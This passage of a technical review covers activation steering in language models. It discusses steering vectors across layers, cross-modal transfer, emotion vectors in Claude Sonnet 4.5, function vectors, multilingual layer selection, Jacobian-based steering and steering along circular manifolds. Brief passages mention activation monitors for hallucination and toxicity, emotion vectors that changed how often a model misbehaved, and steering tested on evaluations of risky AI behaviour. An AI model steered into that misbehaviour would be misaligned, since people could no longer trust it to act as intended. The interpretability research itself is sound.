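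Vectors trained at many different layers gave similar gains, so an early vector might simply turn into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the network. One experiment tested this by measuring the change that an early vector caused at each later layer. In Qwen, the change at the next layer had nearly the same direction for every token, with cosines of at least 0.8 to the average change. These cosines fell with depth but stayed above 0.3, then rose again near the last layer. Yet at each later layer, the change was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. The pattern was similar in Llama.

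Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on behaviour, so Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither new vector matched the original's accuracy. The researchers conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

The paper's own measurements at the end of the network make that conclusion less certain. For every injection layer except the last, the average change in the final activation was similar, with cosines of at least 0.75 between any two layers, although the effects formed two groups, one for layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26. Vectors at different depths may therefore start different computations that lead to a similar result. The test with perpendicular vectors compares alternatives within one layer, so it provides little evidence about whether two layers share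 a mechanism.

The last layer was the exception, as its vector's effect had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the effects of the other layers' vectors. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. In Qwen, the token most similar to it was "To", with a cosine of 0.37, and the increase in probability was concentrated on the first token of the answer.

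The vector is the same at every position, but it acts mainly on the first because raising a token's logit by a fixed amount changes the outcome only where the token was already fairly likely. If the vector raises the logit of "To" by 2, the softmax multiplies the token's odds by e² ≈ 7.4. A probability of 20 per cent at the start of an answer then rises to about 65 per cent, while a probability of 0.01 per cent in the middle of a sentence rises to only 0.07 per cent.

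Sinii and colleagues confirmed this by adding "To" to the end of each prompt without steering the model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step" and the vector's effect was weaker. When the model always chose the most likely token, adding "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs every later token. A vector can thus improve a model's reasoning accuracy while doing little more than choosing its opening word.

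The vector one layer earlier did more. It still has one attention block and one MLP block ahead of it, and the researchers could insert it before, between or after them:

| Where the vector enters the last layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention, as trained | Full gain | Full gain |
| Between attention and the MLP block | More than half the gain | About 70 per cent of the gain |
| After the MLP block | About as good as the last-layer vector | About as good as the last-layer vector |

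Much of the additional benefit therefore comes from how the MLP block responds. In Qwen, sending the vector only into the values of one attention head recovered the rest. The head doesn't need to change which tokens it attends to. Attention weights add up to 1, so shifting every token's value by s shifts the head's output by s, whatever the weights are. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.7(x + s) + 0.3(y + s) = 0.7x + 0.3y + s. A vector trained directly at the point between the attention and MLP blocks did as well as the original in both models.

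Moving the intervention by a single layer also changed which words the best available vector made more likely. The vector at the new layer favoured "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early, and it promoted line breaks and the markers that begin comments in Python code.

Sinii and colleagues also moved complete sets of vectors, one per layer, between related models. Vectors trained on a base model gave the instruction-tuned version 55 to 94 per cent of the gain from its own vectors. Vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version gave the base model 28 to 38 per cent. Vectors from the mathematical version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made the instruction-tuned version worse. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor still share enough of its coordinate system for some vectors to transfer, but using a vector at the same layer in another model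 doesn't guarantee that it will work.

### One layer, a range of layers, or all of them

Steering at several layers usually means adding a different vector at each layer. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) steered at single layers, ranges of neighbouring layers and all layers at once. They studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which generate text and images as one sequence of tokens. For each of eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, they computed two difference-of-means vectors at every layer, one from 100 pairs of short texts and one from 100 pairs of edited images.

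Steering a range of layers had a stronger effect than steering a single layer, and the main experiments used ranges. Each range covered four layers, or eight in Emu3.5, which is deeper. The ranges were placed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network.

Steering at a range of layers also makes a larger total change than steering at one. Ignoring how the layers respond, four unit vectors with a coefficient of 1 add up to a length of 4 if they are parallel and 2 if they are mutually perpendicular, compared with 1 for a single layer. Zeng and colleagues varied the coefficient for each setting until the output broke down, which partly corrects for this difference. Still, the advantage of a range could equally come from vectors that do different things at each layer, as Sinii and colleagues' vectors seem to, so it isn't evidence that the layers share a direction.

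Zeng and colleagues mainly tested whether a vector computed from text also steers images, and whether one computed from images also steers text. A language model compared each steered output with the unsteered one and judged which showed more of the concept. They combined the results over all steering strengths into a score from 0 to 1, and divided the transferred vector's score by the score of the vector computed from the same kind of token as the output. A ratio of 1 means the transferred vector worked just as well.

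In UniAR's middle layers, vectors transferred from text to images averaged 0.84, and those transferred from images to text averaged 0.74. The best depth depended on the direction of transfer. Text vectors steered images best at the middle layers in all three models. Image vectors steered text best at the early layers in UniAR, but at the late layers in Emu3.5 (average 0.87) and Liquid (average 0.91).

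The ratio can be high because the comparison vector steers poorly. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, with average ratios of 1.10 and 1.20. But the image vectors scored only 0.44 and 0.43 on images at the middle layers, compared with 0.83 in UniAR, and Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the high ratios to this weakness. The ratio therefore peaks where the transferred vector does best relative to the comparison vector, which may not be where steering is strongest.

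Transfer also varied by concept. Emotion averaged 0.95 both ways. Size averaged 1.12 from text to images but only 0.32 from images to text, and left versus right failed in most settings. This is good evidence that some directions have related effects on both kinds of token at the same depth. The experiments don't test whether a direction keeps its effect when moved to another depth, because each layer received its own vector.

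Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues combined layers for both steering and detection in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in 2026. They find concept vectors with recursive feature machines, which learn a predictor f of the concept from the activations at one layer and record which directions it is sensitive to:

M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction that increases the prediction fastest. The method then fits a new predictor that uses M to measure distances between activations, which gives more weight to differences along the important directions, and repeats the process. The leading eigenvector of the final M is the concept vector for that layer.

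For example, if the prediction depends only on 3h₁ + 4h₂, every gradient is a multiple of (3, 4, 0), even if the prediction rises in a curve or a sudden step. The leading eigenvector is then (0.6, 0.8, 0). Labelled examples are needed to determine its sign, as with Zou and colleagues' principal components.

Beaglehole and colleagues steer a model by adding to each layer the vector found for that layer. They report that this works for hundreds of concepts and that larger models are easier to steer. The vectors come from predictors, so by the algebra of reading and steering directions they need not steer well. Adding them at many layers may help because each layer is another chance for part of the vector to have an effect. Such an experiment can show that the whole set of vectors is enough to change behaviour, but finding which layer was responsible requires further runs that leave layers out.

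For monitoring, Beaglehole and colleagues project the activation at each layer onto that layer's leading directions and train a final predictor on all the projections together. On "The film never fails to charm", a direction at an early layer might respond to the unpleasant word "fails" while one at a later layer responds to the praise, and the predictor can learn to give the later one more weight. The two directions don't need to be alike, and the later one doesn't need to derive from the earlier. The researchers report that their monitors detected problems such as hallucination and toxic content better than language models asked to judge the same text. This result establishes that the concepts can be decoded from the layers together, but the monitors would work just as well if every layer represented the concepts differently.

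## Studies that use both approaches on the same concept

Adding a separate vector at each layer can change a model's behaviour without showing how the vectors relate to one another. Some studies measure both how a set of vectors affects behaviour and how the vectors are arranged, so each result can be used to check the other. Researchers may be able to predict from the arrangement which vector should work, or at which layer, and can then test the prediction by intervening on the model.

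### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, computed vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they used stories about a character who feels it, written with instructions not to use the emotion's name or synonyms for it. Each emotion's vector is the mean activation on its stories minus the mean activation across all the emotions.

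*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, summarises the results. Related emotions have similar vectors, and the vectors differ mainly along axes that roughly match valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how agitated it is). Adding the vectors changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. In a conversation, the model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, and the directions for the present speaker overlap with those from the third-person stories. This overlap may explain how a vector computed from stories about invented characters can affect the model's own behaviour.

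The same vectors form a psychologically sensible arrangement and also change behaviour, so the two kinds of evidence agree. That doesn't yet show that the arrangement itself affects what the model does. If it does, neighbouring vectors should have similar effects, and a vector's effect on preferences should depend on its valence. Sofroniew and colleagues call their findings "functional emotions", a term they use without implying that the model feels anything.

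### A stable arrangement of vectors that turn

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the arrangement of the 171 emotion vectors stays largely the same across layers. A researcher can check this by computing the cosine for each of the 14,535 pairs at two layers and comparing the two lists. This finding does not contradict the large rotations that Henry and Oskin measured, because the arrangement depends on cosines between different emotions at the same layer, while rotation is measured by the cosine between one emotion's vectors at two layers.

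Suppose that at an early layer the vectors for joy, contentment and fear are

(1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

The cosine is 0.8 between joy and contentment, −0.6 between joy and fear, and −0.48 between contentment and fear. If the following layers rotate the whole space so that (a, b, c) becomes (c, a, b), the vectors become

(0, 1, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6, 0)

All three cosines between emotions are unchanged, but the cosine between an emotion's early-layer and later-layer vectors is 0 for joy, 0.48 for contentment and −0.48 for fear. Adding the later layer's joy vector at the early layer would be a mistake, because its cosine with the early layer's vectors is 0.6 for contentment and 0 for joy.

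A stable arrangement rules out each emotion's vector turning independently of the others, because that would change the cosines between emotions. If all those cosines stay exactly the same between two layers, a single rotation or reflection can map the whole set of directions from one layer to the other. Oskin found approximately this in his small models.

The same pattern can arise even if no layer rotates existing content. Suppose the early vectors occupy three coordinates of a six-dimensional space, and later layers copy each one into the other three. Joy changes from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the other vectors change in the same way. The cosine between any two emotions stays the same, but each vector's cosine with its earlier version is only 0.71. The original components are unchanged, as they would be if neurons at different depths wrote in a fixed basis.

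### How much the words alone explain

An arrangement by valence and arousal could also come from the words in the stories. One of the original study's stories for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. It doesn't contain the word "desperate" but contains many words that tend to occur near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests this explanation with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context.

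The original stories are not public, so the paper follows the same procedure with new ones. It averages the static vectors of the words in each story and tries to identify the emotion from that average. This reproduces the findings that a classifier can decode the emotion, that it still works on new topics, and that it works even though the stories never name the emotion. Directions made only from the static vectors of the emotion words recover most of this, but directions computed from the stories score 0.04 to 0.13 higher in AUC and 0.06 to 0.28 higher in accuracy.

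So decoding an emotion from a story that doesn't name it is weak evidence that the model represents the emotion beyond word associations. A table of word vectors can't reproduce the steering results, because it has no behaviour to change, but those results don't fully rule out word associations as the explanation. A vector that captures only the vocabulary of desperation might still push a model towards desperate acts, because the texts the model learned from describe such acts in that vocabulary. A better test would remove the part of each emotion vector that the static word vectors can predict, then steer with the remainder, scaled to the original vector's length.

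### Function vectors that the logit lens cannot read

For emotions, the results of structural analysis and intervention mostly agree. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports a case where they disagree. The study examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite, without being shown examples. Unlike Shih and colleagues, Nadaf computes them as a difference of means, taking the average activation at the last token of prompts with 15 correct examples and subtracting the average for prompts with 15 incorrect ones.

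Nadaf tested 12 tasks on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =". Nadaf added the vector at one layer, with coefficients from 0.5 to 5. The scores below are for the best layer and coefficient.

| Task | Steering accuracy, range over the six models |
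|---|---|
| Plural of a noun | 0.845 to 1.000 |
| Past tense of a verb | 0.823 to 0.982 |
| English to Spanish | 0.798 to 0.905 |
| Opposite of a word | 0.738 to 0.880 |
| Capital of a country | 0.240 to 0.982 |
| Category a word belongs to | 0.085 to 0.902 |
| First letter of a word | 0.358 to 0.777 |
| Word spelled backwards | 0.028 to 0.393 |
| Text rewritten with the opposite sentiment | 0.045 to 0.198 |

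Steering worked best on tasks that the model could already do to some extent without examples (r = 0.73 to 0.87), so the vectors seem to activate existing abilities.

Nadaf expected some steering vectors to fail even though the logit lens could find the right answer at an intermediate layer. Nadaf applied the lens to the unsteered model and counted it as successful if the right token was among the top ten in more than 10 per cent of cases at any layer. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10 per cent. Out of 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58 and both failed in one. Only the lens succeeded in three, all in Mistral models, and only steering succeeded in ten. In Llama's base model, steering at layer 4 gave the right capital with an accuracy of 0.880, while the lens never exceeded 0.056.

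The scoring probably exaggerates these gaps. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token. The lens's best score for capitals came from that layer, so by this measure an unsteered Llama hardly ever has the right capital among its ten most likely next tokens. That is hard to believe for prompts like "The capital of France is", which suggests that the lens test often used the wrong target token. The steering test was also more lenient, because it accepted the answer anywhere in a short output, usually of up to five tokens. A steered model that wrote "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but fail the lens test.

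The first-letter task shows the problem most clearly. With the vector in place, the right letter showed up in the lens in at most 3.5 per cent of cases at any layer of Llama's base model, but steering was scored as correct in about 36 per cent, so in most of the successes the letter can't have been among the ten most likely next tokens. A model that only repeated the word would have been scored as correct, because the word contains its own first letter.

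Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the function vectors themselves. Even vectors with more than 0.90 accuracy gave fragments such as "deo" and "aday", with hardly any correct answers among the top 50 tokens. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than answers.

That is plausible, but the fragments are not strong evidence for it. One capital-city vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it can't work by favouring a particular answer. The vector could still contain an instruction that becomes readable only after later layers process it, like the refusal vector that Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced through individual attention heads. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8 in Llama. Nadaf acknowledges that the logit lens may be unsuitable for early layers and leaves the tuned lens to later work.

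The effect of steering on the lens may also differ between model families. With one template for the task of naming an object's colour, adding the vector to the instruction-tuned Mistral raised the lens's accuracy from 0.012 to 0.918. In Llama and Gemma, steering hardly changed the lens's output where it had previously failed. Nadaf proposes that Mistral's vectors write the answer into directions that the output matrix reads, while those in the other families change how attention or MLP blocks process the text. The families also split text into tokens differently, so some of the contrast could come from mismatches between the expected token and the one the model writes.

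### Similar directions and successful transfer

Nadaf tested whether vectors from two templates work better on each other's prompts when they point in similar directions. For each of the 56 ordered pairs of templates in a task, Nadaf compared the cosine between the two vectors with the accuracy of the first vector on the second template. The correlation was weak, ranging from −0.20 to 0.13 across the six models, whereas an earlier study of only three tasks had found −0.57. The task a pair belonged to explained 40 to 59 per cent of the variation in transfer, and adding the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more.

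The vectors generally transferred well to other templates. In Llama's base model, the vectors for opposites scored 0.738 on their own template and 0.744 on others, though the vectors for English to Spanish fell from 0.833 to 0.656. Vectors transferred no better between templates with a similar style, such as two questions, than between templates with different styles. How well a vector transferred depended most on how well it worked on its own template (r = 0.80 to 0.93).

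The cosine similarity between vectors is only weakly linked to how well they work, partly because two nearly identical vectors can both be useless. The eight vectors for spelling a word backwards had the strongest shared direction of any task, with 80 per cent of their variation along one component, but they hardly ever produced the right answer. High similarity between vectors from different templates shows that the method finds something consistent, but this may be the format of the examples rather than the operation the model needs to perform.

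The correlations may also combine layers where steering works well with layers where it works poorly. Nadaf counts 4,616 cases in Llama's base model where the vectors had a cosine above 0.8 but transferred poorly. Each model has only 672 pairs of templates, so the count must include the same pairs under several conditions, most likely at different layers. A pair could be well aligned at layer 25 but transfer poorly there because steering at that layer has little effect. Comparing the pairs only at the best steering layer would be a fairer test of whether the cosine predicts transfer.

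Activation patching does not settle which layers matter. Nadaf ran the model with a vector from the wrong template and with one from the right template, then exchanged activations between the two runs. In Llama, the exchange restored accuracy best at layers 12 to 18. Nadaf says these layers overlap substantially with the best steering layers, but in Llama the best steering layers were 2 to 8. The difference may arise because the model needs several layers after the vector is added to produce the activations that later layers use for the task.

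### Choosing the layer from the arrangement of languages

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing the layer at which to steer a model's output language. The rule uses structure alone, without a search through the layers. The paper argues that steering needs a layer where languages share enough structure for the model to write fluently in any of them, but differ enough for a vector to single one out.

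At each layer, the method computes a vector for each of 21 languages by subtracting the mean activation for all the other languages from the mean for that one. It then correlates every pair of vectors and finds the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations. The score for shared structure, which the paper calls multilinguality, is the largest eigenvalue's share of the total:

f = λ_max / Σλ

Separability is s = 1 − f. The rule selects layers where the two curves cross.

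The two scores always add up to 1, so they aren't independent and can cross only where both equal 0.5. The rule therefore amounts to choosing the layer where a single axis accounts for half of the variation in the table.

Multilinguality is also a misleading name for f, because a high f means that the languages differ mainly along one axis. That axis might, for example, separate languages in the Latin alphabet from the others. Each vector measures how one language differs from the rest, so the vectors can't all point the same way. If every language contributes the same number of tokens, they add up to zero. Suppose three languages have mean activations at positions 0, 1 and 5 along one line. Their vectors are then −3, −1.5 and 4.5. All the correlations are 1 or −1, so f is 1 and s is 0, even though the languages are easy to tell apart.

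The effect of the 0.5 cut-off also depends on the number of languages. If N languages are all equally distinct from one another, f is 1/(N − 1), which is 0.5 for three languages and 0.05 for 21. Adding languages to the analysis could therefore change which layer is selected, even though the model hasn't changed.

The rule may still work in practice. At the layers it selects, languages in the same family, such as Romance or Germanic, have similar vectors. The paper tests steering in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using sparse autoencoders trained on English text or on text in many languages. In the translation test, the prompt asks in one language for a translation of an English sentence, while the vector steers the model towards another language. The scores measure how often the output is in the intended language and how good the translation is.

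In Gemma, the multilingual autoencoders beat the English-only ones on every measure, for both translation and summarising. The gains were smaller in LLaMA. But the comparison used each method's best layer, so it is evidence for multilingual training rather than for the layer rule.

The rule can't beat a complete sweep on steering quality, because the sweep also tries the layer that the rule selects, but it could take less computation. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, and the rule can narrow the choice before anyone trains an autoencoder or runs a steering experiment. Robertson and colleagues similarly used directional agreement to shortlist layers. Testing whether the structure itself adds anything requires comparing the selected layer with a choice that takes equally little computation, such as always steering just past the middle. Henry's settling point lost its apparent advantage under a depth-matched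 control of this kind.

### Vectors from the map between two layers

All the vectors so far came from labelled texts. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (ICML 2026), Ayyub and Strand instead compute vectors from the model's response to small changes. Their method, Power Steering, takes the Jacobian J from a source layer to a later target layer and finds the unit vector v that maximises ‖Jv‖. This is the right singular vector of J with the largest singular value. To first order, adding v at the source layer changes the target layer more than adding any other vector of the same length.

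For a large model, J is expensive to compute in full, so Ayyub and Strand use power iteration. This starts from an arbitrary vector and repeatedly replaces v with JᵀJv, rescaled to length 1. Suppose

J = [[3, 0], [0, 1]]

Then JᵀJ multiplies the first coordinate by 9 and leaves the second unchanged. Two steps from (1, 1) give (81, 1) before rescaling, which points almost exactly along (1, 0). Applying the same steps to several vectors while keeping them perpendicular also gives the next most influential directions.

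The calculation takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs of source and target layers, so mapping all of them for one prompt would take the equivalent of roughly 11,700 passes.

Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering on Qwen3-14B with Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition and with MELBO. Like Power Steering, MELBO looks for a vector that strongly changes a later layer, but it finds the vector by nonlinear optimisation instead of from the Jacobian. They tested the methods on seven of Anthropic's evaluations of risky behaviour in advanced AI, scoring the logits of the first answer token and using a language model to judge complete answers.

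Power Steering and MELBO steered more strongly than the contrastive vectors and transferred better from one evaluation to another. Their logit scores were similar. MELBO did modestly better on complete answers but needed much more compute for each pair of layers.

The similar logit scores suggest that a linear approximation finds much of what the nonlinear search finds. The comparison with contrastive vectors is harder to interpret because Power Steering produces several unlabelled directions, each of which could be added with either sign. Someone has to test which of them affects the behaviour of interest, and having more candidates gives the method more chances to find a strong one. A large effect on a later layer also does not mean that a direction represents a concept, since the model may be just as sensitive to a change in formatting.

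### Steering around a circle

For some concepts, no single vector can have the right effect on every input. One example is the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle. Joshua Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that models use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares steering along such a circle with steering in a straight line.

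The geometry of an ideal circle shows why the two should differ. If the seven days are spaced 51.4 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this vector to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), a point 1.76 from the centre that lies between the directions of Wednesday and Thursday. The vector therefore moves Thursday back towards Wednesday instead of forward to Friday, so "one day later" can't be a single direction on this circle. Rotating the plane by 51.4 degrees moves every day to the next.

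Even with the right vector for a given starting day, the path matters. Suppose a researcher steers from Monday to Friday. Both methods start and finish at the same points, but they differ in between:

| Halfway from Monday to Friday | Straight line | Along the circle through midweek |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 0.22 | 1 |
| Nearest day | Saturday and Sunday, equally | Wednesday |
| Highest dot product with any day's vector | 0.20 | 1 |
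| Lowest dot product with any day's vector | −0.22 | −0.90 |

Halfway along the straight line, the dot products with the seven days are nearly equal, so the activation hardly distinguishes between the days. The values are slightly higher for the weekend days and lowest for Wednesday. If later layers depend on these dot products, the model should become uncertain about the day, and tokens that aren't days may become more likely than any day.

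Goodfire found this kind of failure in Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers gave the model questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?" and fitted one curve through its activations for the seven days and another through its output probabilities. To measure how far apart two outputs p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√p_i − √q_i)²)

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. If one output gives Monday 80 per cent and Tuesday 20 per cent, and another reverses them, the distance is 0.45. The outputs also formed a rough circle under this measure, because a model that answers "Monday" gives more probability to Sunday and Tuesday than to Thursday.

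When the researchers moved an activation along the fitted curve, the most likely answer changed one day at a time from Monday to Friday, and the outputs followed their own circle. When they moved it in a straight line, the outputs left that circle, and the model predicted tokens that weren't days of the week.

Goodfire also ran the test in reverse. It searched for interventions that would move the outputs around the circle of answers, without using the circle in the activations. The resulting activations traced a curve similar in shape to the one fitted to ordinary activations. This is better evidence than successful steering alone, because many different changes to an activation can produce the same output, so the search could have ended up far from the model's natural path. Goodfire reports similar results for months, letters, ages, an artificial task with a geometry chosen in advance,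 and a model that predicts the position of a car on a hill.

The structural analysis and the intervention agree more closely in this study than in the others, because the fitted shape predicts the outcome at every point along the path, not only at its end. The result is compatible with Olah's version of the linear representation hypothesis, which allows two-dimensional features, but not with the narrower assumption that a concept needs only one direction.

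The comparison also varies only the shape of the path, so it tests a single direction against a curved path, but not one layer against many. Llama could represent the days in a circle at both layer 10 and layer 20, but in different planes, so a curved path fitted at layer 10 would be wrong at layer 20. A concept could also lie along a straight line at every layer, with the line's direction changing from one layer to the next. Steering at several layers would then require a different vector at each, but no curved path.
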